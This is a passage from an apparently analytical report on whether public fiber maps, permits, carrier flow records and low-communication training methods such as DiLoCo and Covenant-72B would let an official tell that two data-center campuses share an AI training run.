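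The boom may also have raised the starting probability. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big Fiber's $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026) quotes Ron Westfall, an analyst at HyperFrame Research, who attributes much of the demand for dark fiber to companies that can't get enough electricity in one place and therefore connect several campuses. If he is right, shared runs have become more common, and the official should start above 20 percent for any two large campuses with the same owner. But this increase comes from knowing about the power shortage, so it would apply even if the official had no information about cables.

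The absence of a new route has also become less informative because most data centers are already close to fiber. Stankey said that more than 80 percent of mapped US data centers are within a mile of AT&T's network, and more than 90 percent are within ten miles. If the distances of two randomly paired data centers from the network were independent, both would be within a mile of it about 64 percent of the time. A nearby cable may not have spare strands, but connecting two such sites might take only a short trench at each end.

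### Cables to remote places

Large AI campuses may be the exceptions to Stankey's figures, because developers now look for places with available power, and many of these are far from the cities where networks meet. In the same blog post that quotes Westfall, Sterling Perrin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, lists West Texas, Ohio, Tennessee, Louisiana and Georgia as regions where AI campuses are expanding.

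A cable to a remote campus is better evidence of a shared training run than a cable between two cities. If a cable crosses a hundred miles of farmland and ends at one company's site, the route shows who the cable is for, even without the carrier's records, because few other customers would pay for it. Its capacity can also be far larger than a remote town could use, which seems to leave training as the main explanation.

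Converge Digest's *Nokia ICE7 drives 100 Tbps optical corridor across the Midwest* reports that Aureon, a regional carrier, has connected a data-center development in North Dakota to the Chicago area with 100 Tbps of capacity, expandable to 400 Tbps. In a five-second training step, 100 Tbps could carry the gradients of a model with about 31 trillion parameters. A chatbot sends each user only a few kilobits of text per second, so serving text to millions of people would use a tiny part of the link. Filling it with video would take ten million people watching 10 Mbps streams at once.

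But a carrier doesn't size a long link only for the traffic it expects, and Aureon designed this route for future growth. At Meta's rate, 100 Tbps is only about two fiber pairs' worth. The capacity therefore shows that the carrier expects a large data center to move a lot of data, which would also be true of a site that stored video or rented out computers.

Remote locations also attract several companies at once. Ziply Fiber, a carrier in the Northwest, has finished a fiber ring in Quincy, Washington, which its manager called "one of the most important data center markets in the country" (Krishnan 2026, *Ziply Fiber Completes Redundant Fiber Ring in Quincy, Washington*). Each site on the ring can send data in two directions, so a single cut doesn't disconnect it. Ziply built the ring for every cloud company in the area. A second cable to a remote campus may likewise be only a backup in case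 the first one breaks.

The destination of a cable from a remote site is usually more informative than its starting point. One would expect any large site in North Dakota to have a route to a hub like Chicago. But a new cable straight from one remote AI campus to another would bypass the places where either site could reach the internet or its users. If one company owned both campuses, the most likely explanation would be joint training or some other close division of AI work. The new routes that Zayo, Light Source and Aureon announced instead connect cities to each other, or a remote site to a city. The one link in this section that its owner openly sells as a way to join two clusters runs on fiber leased from a carrier.

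## Mapping buried fiber from public records

The companies in these deals chose to announce them. To find an unannounced cable, the official would need a map of the buried network, and carriers mostly don't publish complete ones. In *InterTubes*, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) tried to draw such a map of the continental United States from public sources alone, which makes their study a good test of how much of a buried network outsiders can reconstruct.

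"InterTubes" maps long-haul links, meaning links that run at least 30 miles, connect cities of at least 100,000 people, or carry the fiber of at least two companies. It mostly leaves out the fiber inside cities.

### From published maps to shared conduits

The researchers started with nine large carriers and cable companies, including AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and Zayo, whose published maps gave the routes in detail. These maps yielded 512 conduits between 267 cities.

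Next, the researchers checked the routes against public records and looked for companies that shared a path. The most useful records concerned rights-of-way, the strips of land along roads, railways and pipelines where a company has permission to lay cable. Many public bodies had put these records online for reasons unrelated to mapping the internet. Plans for a parkway near Orlando showed Comcast's cable beside lines belonging to another carrier and two utilities. In Urbana, Illinois, a city council update included photographs of fiber that Comcast and AT&T had laid there.

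The third step added 11 companies whose maps showed which cities they connected but not the path between them. The researchers provisionally placed each of these links along the nearest known right-of-way, usually a road or railway.

Finally, the researchers went back to the records to confirm or correct these guesses. To find Sprint's path between Los Angeles and San Francisco, they searched the web for the two cities, the names of likely carriers and "IRU", a type of long-term lease common for dark fiber. They found a U.S. Tax Court document showing that Sprint shared the route with AT&T, Verizon and others. Often they only had to rule out alternatives, because few rights-of-way connect any two cities.

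Some conclusions rested on several documents. For the route between Gainesville and Ocala in Florida, a lease showed that Cox used fiber belonging to the carrier Level 3. A news article reported that Comcast also leased fiber from Level 3, and its map included the same route. The researchers concluded that all three companies were in one conduit. This is reasonable, but if they had mapped Level 3's cable to the wrong road, they would have mapped Cox and Comcast to the wrong road too.

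### Nineteen carriers in one conduit

The finished map had 542 conduits connecting 273 cities and covered 20 companies. The researchers counted each company's use of a conduit as a separate link, for a total of 2,411, so the average conduit held fiber for more than four companies.

About 90 percent of the conduits held fiber from at least two of these companies, and more than half held fiber from at least four. Twelve conduits held fiber from more than 17. Nineteen of the 20 companies shared a conduit between Phoenix and Tucson, between Salt Lake City and Denver, and between Philadelphia and New York. Companies share conduits to save on digging, and in places like the Rocky Mountains there are few other routes.

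Durairajan and colleagues studied conduit sharing because one digging accident could disconnect many carriers at once. Sharing is also a problem for the official investigating two campuses, because knowing exactly where a conduit runs doesn't help much if 19 companies have fiber in it.

Even the long lists of tenants were incomplete. The researchers compared their map with 4.9 million traceroutes, which list the routers a message passes through as it crosses the internet. Router names often include clues to their owner and city. On the conduit between Portland and Seattle, the map showed 18 companies, and the traceroutes suggested another 13.

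The traceroutes also picked up companies that weren't on the map. SoftLayer, a hosting company owned by IBM, had traffic on 30 conduits, compared with 21 for Verizon. The 20 mapped companies didn't include Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, so today's largest buyers of fiber for AI would be missing too. Traceroutes probably wouldn't reveal their private links between training sites, since the measurements travel over the public internet.

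### The missing third

Durairajan and colleagues wrote that their map was incomplete. In *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018) later located some of the gaps. They needed the length of every conduit to study why data takes longer to cross the United States than the length of the fiber would suggest.

The version of the data that Bozkurt and colleagues received had 540 conduits. For 31 of them, about 6 percent, the path was unknown and the data contained only the straight-line distance between the two ends. Those 31 conduits made up 33 percent of the total length. (Bozkurt and colleagues call this a share of fiber miles, but they measured conduits rather than strands, so this report would call it a share of route miles.) The true share is probably higher, because the typical conduit with a known path is 20 percent longer than the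 straight-line distance. If the same holds for the other 31, they account for about 37 percent.

The conduits with unknown paths are all long and mostly run east to west, while none with a known path is longer than 1,000 kilometers. Microsoft's campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia are about 1,130 kilometers apart. An outsider could try to piece together a route of that length from shorter conduits, but the typical conduit is 167 kilometers long. The route would take about seven of them, and several combinations would usually be plausible. The map is therefore weakest at the distances where a new link between regions would be most informative.

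The map's tenant lists also had errors, some of which could be found by comparing published travel times with the speed of light in fiber. AT&T reported that data took 5 milliseconds to make a round trip between Chicago and Indianapolis on its network. The shortest path along the conduits that the map assigned to AT&T was 928 kilometers, which light in fiber would need at least 9.1 milliseconds to cover both ways. The map showed a 323-kilometer conduit between the two cities but did not list AT&T as a tenant.

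Seven of the 259 city pairs with published times were impossible in this way, and the conduits assigned to 8 of the 20 companies didn't form a connected network. A company's absence from a conduit on the map is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there.

A carrier's own map isn't always exact either. One fiber provider told Bozkurt and colleagues that published maps contain routes copied from Google Maps driving directions, to hide the real ones from competitors. The researchers knew of no case where this changed a route's length much.

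They also compared the map with a detailed route file from Zayo's website. The two agreed well on most conduits under 500 kilometers, and Zayo's shortest route was typically 8 percent longer than the map's. But between Atlanta and Nashville, Zayo's route was 619 kilometers and the map's was 405. Between Reno and Salt Lake City, Zayo had three separate routes of 841 to 1,019 kilometers, so someone who learned that a customer had leased Zayo fiber between those cities still wouldn't know which route it followed.

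### Newer maps

The 2015 map has probably stayed more accurate about where conduits run than about which companies use them. Conduits rarely go out of use, and companies keep pulling new cables through old ones. But carriers have merged (Level 3 was part of CenturyLink by 2018), and the map omits anything built since, such as the 3,000 miles of new routes in Zayo's deal with NVIDIA.

Anderson (2022) presented iGDB, an open global database of 8,323 paths on land and 511 undersea cables. All of the land paths are approximations that follow the shortest right-of-way between two places, because many carriers regard the exact routes of their cables as a security risk. iGDB covers far more territory than the 2015 map, but it doesn't use the permits and leases that made the older map convincing. Anderson expects carriers to become less willing to publish even the locations of their network sites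 as political pressure on them grows.

Lang, Roughan and Ye (2026) faced the same problem in *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model*, a study modeled partly on the American one. They had no data on the actual conduits, so they took the published maps of six networks, worked out which road or railway each link probably followed, and assumed that all the fiber along a road shares a single corridor. They found 51 sections of road, railway or undersea cable where a single failure would cut every link using that section. All six networks depended on nine of these sections.

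Because the method counts cables on opposite sides of a road as one, the result shows where networks probably run together and may overstate the sharing. The published maps also differed greatly in detail. The academic network's map included 33 regional towns, while the map of Telstra, one of the country's largest carriers, showed only the eight capitals.

Companies also sell maps of fiber. Durairajan and colleagues found in 2015 that these services typically covered five to seven national carriers and didn't explain where their data came from. The commercial maps looked much like the researchers' own, perhaps only because everyone had used the same documents. Newer products may be better, and a government could ask the seller about its sources.

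A map of where fiber exists is of little use inside cities. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Monitoring* (2026), a study of using buried fiber as a vibration sensor, mapped the Tel Aviv area by entering addresses on telecom operators' customer websites, which show whether a building can get fiber service. Most streets had fiber on at least one side, and the researchers judged it reasonable to treat the street map as the fiber map. The official can assume that some fiber path connects two data centers in the same city.

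### Three public signals of shared routes

Outsiders who can't see the conduits might still infer from other public data that two networks share a physical path. Sahoo and Acharya (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Disjoint in Name Only*. The paper is motivated by the situation of customers who buy a backup connection from a second carrier and may not know that both carriers' cables lie in the same trench.

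They define the hidden overlap between two such paths as

overlap = (weight of the physical places both paths use) / (weight of the places either path uses)

where each conduit, building or landing point gets a weight according to how hazardous it is. The result is 0 if the paths share nothing and 1 if they share everything. Outsiders can't calculate it, because they don't know all the places a path uses. Sahoo and Acharya therefore looked for public signs of overlap and measured how often each sign also appeared by chance or in pairs that were less likely to share anything.

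The first possible sign of a shared cable is timing. When a cable breaks, networks send each other messages listing the addresses they can no longer reach, and public archives keep these messages. If two groups of networks send a burst of them within the same minute, they may have lost the same cable. Sahoo and Acharya replayed the messages around five incidents in 2024, four of which cut undersea cables. None of the 12 pairs of groups they watched had bursts in the same minute, but when they shifted one group's record in time at random, bursts coincided in 44 percent of trials, so they rejected the signal. The real failures had unfolded over many minutes, and different networks reacted at different times.

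The second sign was shared buildings. PeeringDB is a public registry where network operators list the buildings in which they can connect to other operators. For each pair among 47 operators, Sahoo and Acharya divided the number of buildings that both listed by the number that at least one listed, and treated a ratio of 0.20 or more as a warning. Pairs from the same region averaged 0.094, and pairs from different regions averaged 0.024. One campus in Marseille housed both operators in 153 of the pairs, which is the number of pairs that 18 operators would form.

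The third sign was undersea cables coming ashore within 25 kilometers of each other. On 12 routes between continents, 31 to 100 percent of cable pairs did so.

| Signal | How often it appeared in pairs expected to share a failure | How often it appeared in the comparison | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure messages in the same minute | 0 of 12 | 44 percent | Rejected |
| Shared buildings | Not measured | 1.5 percent | Kept |
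| Nearby cable landings | 10 of 11 | 10.3 percent | Kept |

In the odds formula for new cables, the landing signal would multiply the odds of shared exposure by about nine (0.909 / 0.103), which is probably too high. The ten successes come from only three incidents, and six came from one incident off West Africa, where four cables failed together and made six pairs. Two of the Red Sea successes involve SEA-ME-WE-5, which isn't among the three cables the paper lists as cut in that incident.

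The comparison pairs for the building signal came from different parts of the world, where operators would share few buildings anyway. The low rate of 1.5 percent therefore doesn't show that the signal can distinguish two neighboring operators that share a path from two that don't.

Sahoo and Acharya treat one signal as a reason to ask the carrier for proof, and two signals about connected objects as corroboration, but they don't give a probability for either. Their strongest example is a pair of East African cables, SEACOM and EASSy, which land at three of the same places and failed together in May 2024. SEACOM and a company in the EASSy consortium also list 14 of the same buildings. Even for these cables, they don't claim that any particular customer's two connections share a path.

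The two surviving signals concern coastal landings and the buildings where many networks meet. They would help little with two training sites on land, because a private link between the campuses may use neither. Sahoo and Acharya propose a fourth signal for buried routes but haven't tested it. Delay depends mainly on the length of the fiber, so if two carriers' connections between the same cities have almost identical delays, they may follow the same route. They add that separate routes can have similar lengths, so a match would only be a reason to look further.

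Bozkurt and colleagues' measurements suggest that outsiders would struggle with this test. They had servers near both ends of about half the mapped conduits, but the delay was close to what the conduit's length implied on only 11 percent of all conduits. Some of the data took detours, and some of the lengths were wrong. On ESnet, an American research network whose cable lengths they knew accurately, the fastest round trips were typically within about 3 percent of the expected time. Delay is a precise measure of length for someone who knows the cable and can send signals straight through it, and a carrier is more likely than an outsider to meet those conditions.

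Traceroutes can't replace a map either, because a single step in a traceroute can hide several cables. *A hop away from everywhere* (Carisimo, Barford and colleagues, 2023) describes routers in São Paulo and Tokyo that appeared directly connected, although no undersea cable runs directly between South America and Asia.

### What the records add for two campuses

The official could use these methods to establish that a continuous path of conduits joins two campuses, and often who built it or holds the right-of-way. Identifying who uses the fiber is harder because several companies can be involved. A landowner grants the right-of-way to a conduit owner, who sells space to a carrier, who leases strands to a customer, who may rent out computers to someone else. Public records usually don't identify anyone past the carrier, as with the permits for Zayo's new routes. The Florida lease that named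 Cox is an exception.

Shared conduits make the search harder. If each of the 19 carriers between Salt Lake City and Denver had one 144-strand cable in the conduit, there would be 2,736 strands. Epoch AI's largest model would need ten of them, about 0.4 percent, if the gradient exchange took the whole training step. The records wouldn't show which ten, or whether anyone had leased them.

The tenant lists can still shorten an investigation. A carrier with fiber on every leg of a route could sell an end-to-end link by itself, so the official would ask that carrier first. This would miss some possible sellers, since carriers also lease fiber from each other.

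The records are most useful where there are few conduits. Durairajan and colleagues found dense fiber in the Northeast and along the coasts, but very little in the upper plains and around where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. A campus in one of these areas might have only one or two routes out, each used by a few companies, so the official would have a manageable number of leases to request.

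None of these records describes the traffic. In their 2015 study, Durairajan and colleagues used traceroutes to find which conduits were popular with public internet traffic. They had no measurements of traffic volume, so they used popularity as a proxy for it.

### Where the records are closed

Durairajan and colleagues thought that others could repeat their work in any country with similar source material. Their method depends on documents that agencies and companies post on public websites. Where land and permit records are closed, as in China, the second and fourth steps fail. An outsider would have only carriers' maps, if carriers publish any, and guesses about which roads the cables follow, much as in the Australian study. This could suggest where cables probably run, but would offer little evidence of who shares them.

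Satellite pictures could fill some of the gap. Near Laurel, Mississippi, Durairajan and colleagues used them to confirm a stretch of Level 3's cable that followed no known road or railway. But they already knew where to look from Level 3's map. Without it, they would have had to pick out one strip of land among many, and the picture alone wouldn't have shown whether the strip held fiber, a gas line or both.

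A failed search is also weaker evidence where permit records are closed. In the United States, a new 700-mile cable should leave permits in dozens of places, so if a thorough search finds none, the official has some reason to think that no one dug a new route, though the campuses could still be using existing fiber. In a country that doesn't release permits, the same search would find nothing whether or not the cable was there.

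## Training over ordinary network links

Searching for a new cable only helps if the training run needs one. Epoch AI's ring and Microsoft's AI WAN serve runs in which the sites exchange large amounts of data at every step. Low-communication training needs much less capacity, and in 2026 two groups reported training models this way over connections that require no new cable.

### One exchange per round

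Suppose two campuses start with identical copies of a model. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Each site trains its own copy on its own text for H steps, without contacting the other site.
2. Each site subtracts its new copy from the one it started with. The result is a list of total changes, with one entry for each parameter.
3. The sites exchange these lists and average them.
4. Both sites apply the average to the copy they started with. They now have identical models again and can begin the next round.

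With M sites, the average change is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

where θ is the copy that all sites started with and θ₁ to θ_M are their copies at the end of the round. The list of changes is as long as a gradient, so a whole round sends about as much data as a single step of synchronous training. Traffic therefore falls by a factor of H.

The idea is decades old. In a simple version, called local SGD, the sites average their copies. Other researchers used the idea for federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data, and added a second optimizer for step 4. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method to language models and named it DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the sites could train alone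 for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. With five-second steps, they would contact each other about every 42 minutes.

Merging reduces quality somewhat because the copies have learned from different text. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that the changes from different copies have little in common and are almost at right angles to each other. Averaging eight equally long changes at right angles gives a change only 1/√8, or about 35%, as long as each one. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model, so that merging doesn't shorten the change. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

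The original DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the size of each burst, because the sites still send changes to the whole model at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends the changes to each fragment at a different time while the chips keep training. The sites can also round the numbers they send. Douillard and colleagues found that 4 bits per number worked about as well as 16, while 2 bits raised the loss by 32 percent.

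### Google DeepMind's run across four regions

The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, mainly addresses hardware failures. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A coordinating program collects fragments from the learners, merges them and sends back the result.

The program doesn't wait for every learner. In most of the experiments, it needed only one learner to report, then gave the others a grace period of up to one step. The average gave more weight to learners that had processed more text. A learner that has been down for a long time can rejoin by copying the current model from a healthy one.

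The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful work. A synchronous system that carries on with fewer chips after a failure, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5, managed 58 percent. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), compares the 88 percent with 27 percent, the result for a system that can't carry on with fewer chips.

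Google also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. It used eight learners, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Douillard reported that the run used 2 to 5 Gbps of long-distance capacity, which he considered relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers. Five Gbps is about 0.6 percent of one 800 Gbps wavelength. He didn't specify whether the figure was per region or for all four combined.

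The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center. Douillard also wrote that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. That comparison favors the method because the conventional run had to use the same low-capacity links. Douillard and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve enough capacity in advance.

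Google's other bandwidth figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained at eight data centers, with one second of computing per step. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, synchronous training needed 198 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps. The Decoupled DiLoCo figure is close to a rough estimate of the data exchanged per step, since the learners exchange one of 24 fragments each time and 5 billion parameters × 4 bits / 24 is 0.83 gigabits.

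On a set of text and image benchmarks, 5-billion-parameter models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. For the 12-billion-parameter run, Google reports speed rather than scores. A small difference in benchmark scores can reflect a large amount of wasted computing. In the same paper, training a 2-billion-parameter model on five times as much text raised its average text score by only 2.7 points. At that rate, a gain of 0.3 points would take about 20 percent more text. Scores also varied by several tenths of a point between runs, so the experiment can't show whether the method wastes a fifth of the computing or none of it.

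Adding learners seems to hurt model performance. When the researchers went from eight learners to 16 with a 2-billion-parameter model, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 33.6, although the text scores hardly changed. They expect the loss to be smaller for larger models trained on more text.

They also tested adding learners partway through a run, to imitate a day-night cycle in which more chips are free at certain hours. Training finished sooner, with no clear loss of quality. If Google did this, a data center could join a run for a few hours and then return to other work. An official asking whether two sites worked on the same run would then also need to ask during which hours each site took part.

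### Covenant-72B

Google controlled all the chips in its experiment, whereas *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join. The company Covenant AI organized the run, using a public blockchain to coordinate participants and a scoring system to check whether each contribution improved the model. Each round had at most 20 contributors and an average of 16.9, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point.

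The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, about a thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4.

In each round, the participants trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. They sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank each participant's list of changes from 2.3 terabits to about 16 gigabits. Each participant stored the remainder and added most of it to the next round's changes.

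Lidin and colleagues report that the 70 seconds assumed links of at most 500 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. But 70 seconds is too short for these speeds. Uploading 16 gigabits at 110 Mbps takes more than two minutes, and downloading the lists of 19 other participants at 500 Mbps takes about ten. The 70 seconds would be roughly right if the limits applied to each GPU, letting a participant download at about 4 Gbps. Averaged over a whole round, each participant would download at only about 0.24 Gbps.

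Each participant uploaded its results to Cloudflare's commercial storage and downloaded the others' results from there. A participant's internet provider could have seen only traffic to and from Cloudflare, but Cloudflare's systems handled the whole group's results. Covenant AI also did not want to hide the run, and the blockchain that coordinated it is public.

The model's quality was similar to that of older models trained in ordinary data centers:

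| Model | Parameters | Training text | MMLU (knowledge) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models had different training data and recipes. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so matching it doesn't prove that the method can produce a leading model in 2026. The result is still encouraging, because INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained earlier over the internet on a similar amount of text, scored only 32.7 on MMLU.

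### A two-trillion-parameter model

Nobody has published a low-communication run with a model anywhere near the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters. One can estimate its traffic by assuming that traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Two trillion is about 167 times 12 billion, so Google's 2 to 5 Gbps becomes

167 × (2 to 5 Gbps) ≈ 330 to 830 Gbps

or roughly one 800 Gbps wavelength, compared with eight for synchronous training with each exchange spread over a five-second step.

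The requirement could be lower. One fragment of a 2-trillion-parameter model is about 330 gigabits at 4 bits per change, so sending one every five seconds takes 67 Gbps. At 16 bits, it takes 270 Gbps. The bandwidth needed is therefore less uncertain than the quality of the resulting model. Two trillion parameters is 28 times the size of Covenant-72B. Google's researchers expect larger models to lose less from merging, but the evidence for that trend comes from models with no more than 9 billion parameters.

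Traffic at internet exchanges, where networks hand data to each other, gives a sense of scale. The Amsterdam exchange, AMS-IX, carried 35.66 exabytes in 2025 and peaked at 15 Tbps in April 2026, according to Techzine's *Dutch internet exchange sets new record* (2026). Its 2025 total works out to an average of 9 Tbps. DE-CIX, a company based in Germany, carried 79 exabytes across all its exchanges in 2025, according to Bluewin's *Global data traffic increases significantly* (2026). That is an average of 20 Tbps.

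| Traffic | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter run | 2 to 5 Gbps |
| A 2-trillion-parameter model, scaled up from that run | 0.33 to 0.83 Tbps |
| The same model with synchronous training | 6.4 Tbps |
| AMS-IX, average for 2025 | 9 Tbps |
| AMS-IX, peak in April 2026 | 15 Tbps |
| All DE-CIX exchanges, average for 2025 | 20 Tbps |

Google's run would have been about 0.03 percent of the Amsterdam peak, far too little to notice. The scaled-up run would be 2 to 6 percent of the peak, which is also hard to pick out because total traffic varies by more than that for ordinary reasons. Telecompaper's *DE-CIX sees record internet traffic with GTA VI pre-downloads* (2026) reports that traffic at DE-CIX's Frankfurt exchange reached 22.30 Tbps on November 10, 2026, when players began downloading the game *Grand Theft Auto VI* before its release. The downloads helped raise the peak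 19 percent above the old record. That increase of about 3.6 Tbps is more than four times the upper estimate for the training run.

A single customer sending 330 to 830 Gbps without pause would be easier to notice than a change in the total. AMS-IX has more than 900 connected networks with 69.57 Tbps of active ports, or about 77 Gbps each on average, so that customer would use four to eleven times the average member's whole capacity. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because a company would more likely link its campuses over its own fiber or a wavelength it buys than through a public exchange.

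### What flow records would show

Suppose two campuses train the 2-trillion-parameter model together over a shared backbone, and the official obtains the carrier's flow records. The records would show 3.6 to 9 petabytes a day (330 to 830 Gbps) going each way between the two sites' addresses. If the company encrypted the data, as companies routinely do between sites, the official could not tell what it was even from the packets themselves.

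Even so, the official would learn more from the records than from a permit or a lease. The records would show that the two campuses exchange data, and how much. Registries of internet addresses often show which company holds an address, though not who rents its machines. If the carrier kept months of records, the official could also see when the traffic began, and whether that was soon after the second campus opened.

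Traffic records from ordinary network links would be poor evidence of training, because encrypted backups and copies of datasets or finished models also look like long transfers of unreadable data between the same two addresses.

The direction and timing of traffic offer some help in identifying a shared run. The sites in a shared run send each other about the same amount of data, whereas a backup goes mostly one way. But two sites that back each other up or share a database also send data both ways. A run like Covenant-72B would produce a burst every 21 minutes. Google's method has no such rhythm, because the learners exchange a fragment at every step and the fragments are similar in size to keep the peak load down.

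The records would be most useful as a basis for questions. Suppose a company claimed that its two campuses did unrelated work, but a carrier's logs showed nine petabytes a day going each way between them for two months. The company would have to explain what the data was. The explanation could be innocent, but checking it would require access to the company's own systems.

Much of the traffic would never appear in carriers' flow records. Google almost certainly sent its 2 to 5 Gbps over its own network, and outside carriers have no flow records for that or for leased dark fiber. Cloud companies can see more when the AI developer is their customer. Transformer points out that they collect data on their clients' computer use as well as their network traffic. A cloud company that saw one client keep thousands of GPUs busy at two sites, with a steady flow between them, would have much stronger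 evidence of a shared training run than a carrier that saw only the flow.

### Recognizing training by its traffic

Some researchers have tried to learn about training from network traffic without reading its content, but most of this work addresses an easier question than the official's.

Encryption leaves the size, direction and timing of packets visible. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) used standard classification programs to work out from these features what type of model the devices were training. *FLARE* (2025) applied a similar method to wireless traffic, using a program to classify recordings cut into pieces of 250 to 300 seconds. The program chose between two types of neural network, one common for images and the other for sequences such as text.

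In both cases the researchers already knew that the traffic came from training. FLARE's developers acknowledge that their system works only when this is known, and that it can't reliably separate training from unrelated traffic. A carrier would have to separate the two first. The models in these studies also train on small devices that report to a central server, and their traffic may have little in common with that of two large campuses exchanging fragments of a language model.

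*LLMPrism* (2025) comes closer to the official's question. It is designed to help companies that rent out GPUs find faults in their customers' training jobs, which they can't look inside. GPUs in the same job exchange data with each other and not with GPUs in other jobs. The software therefore takes the network flows from a short period, such as one minute, and puts any two GPUs that communicate into the same group. Each final group is one job.

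This effectively answers the fifth question, whether machines work on one run, but only for someone who operates the data center and already knows which machines are GPUs. The same rule would show much less if an outsider applied it to two campuses. A carrier sees the addresses at the edge of each site, and almost any two sites with the same owner exchange some traffic, so the rule would put them all in one group. Measurements that an operator could make inside the building belong with the proposals to monitor data centers.

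Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms on a backbone, because training is rare there. Suppose, as an invented example, that a carrier has 100,000 large flows, ten of them training, and that a program catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. That program would be very accurate by the standards of the field, but it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged flow in a hundred would be training. As with fiber leases, checking two campuses that the official already suspects would be much easier.

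In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judges that monitoring internet traffic is likely ineffective against developers determined to avoid regulation, and puts more trust in chip tracking and whistleblowers.

### Volunteers and companies with a few large sites

Training runs that use these methods are still far smaller than the largest ones. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest internet-based projects had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. The scale of internet-based projects had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest developers, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held.

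Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, mainly because volunteers would need to gather so much hardware. It considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle. It estimates that folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. It bases a higher limit of about 3 × 10²⁷ on the Bitcoin network, which has about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

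Training also becomes less efficient as more sites join. According to Epoch AI, training eight copies of the model instead of one takes about 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same quality. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the computing needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as one copy.

Both problems are much smaller for a company with two or three large campuses, which already has the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data center like Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful calculations per second, more than 300 times as many as the largest internet-based network it found. Two such sites could do about 5 × 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days, ten times as many as were used to train Grok 4. With two sites, the company would also need only two copies of the model, which by Epoch AI's rule takes about 14 percent more computing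 than one copy.

Epoch AI excludes such companies from its forecast. It thinks governments can track their computing relatively easily, partly because a dedicated fiber network would connect their sites. An article in Transformer similarly argues that even a developer with many small sites would need large and visible fiber construction to link them. It also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who note that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train the largest models. The point about ownership still holds, since low-communication training needs at least as many chips as synchronous training. The argument from fiber is weaker, because a one-wavelength link requires no construction if a carrier already has fiber near both sites.

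Fiber may still be cheaper, since it adds only about $4 billion to Epoch AI's $240 billion cluster. If a company split a cluster of that price between two sites and low-communication training wasted an eighth of the computing, the company would lose $30 billion worth of computing. A company that expected such a loss would build the links and train synchronously, and outsiders could look for the construction.

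If the loss shrinks as models grow, a company might choose Decoupled DiLoCo for its tolerance of broken chips, which matters more in bigger clusters, and need much less fiber as a side effect. Google describes the method as practical for production-level pre-training, but the largest model it has reported training this way has 12 billion parameters, 0.6 percent as many as Behemoth.

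## China's national computing network

A new cable between two AI campuses is weaker evidence of a shared training run in China than in the United States. The Chinese government is openly linking computing centers across the country as public infrastructure, so almost any such cable has an ordinary explanation. The state also controls the long-distance carriers and decides much of what they publish.

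### East Data, West Computing

The program, called "East Data, West Computing", began in February 2022 and aims to process data from the crowded east in western regions, where power is cheaper. A manager at the carrier China Mobile put the price of electricity for computing centers in Inner Mongolia at 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. The government has since set up eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, a translation of an October 2026 article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie.

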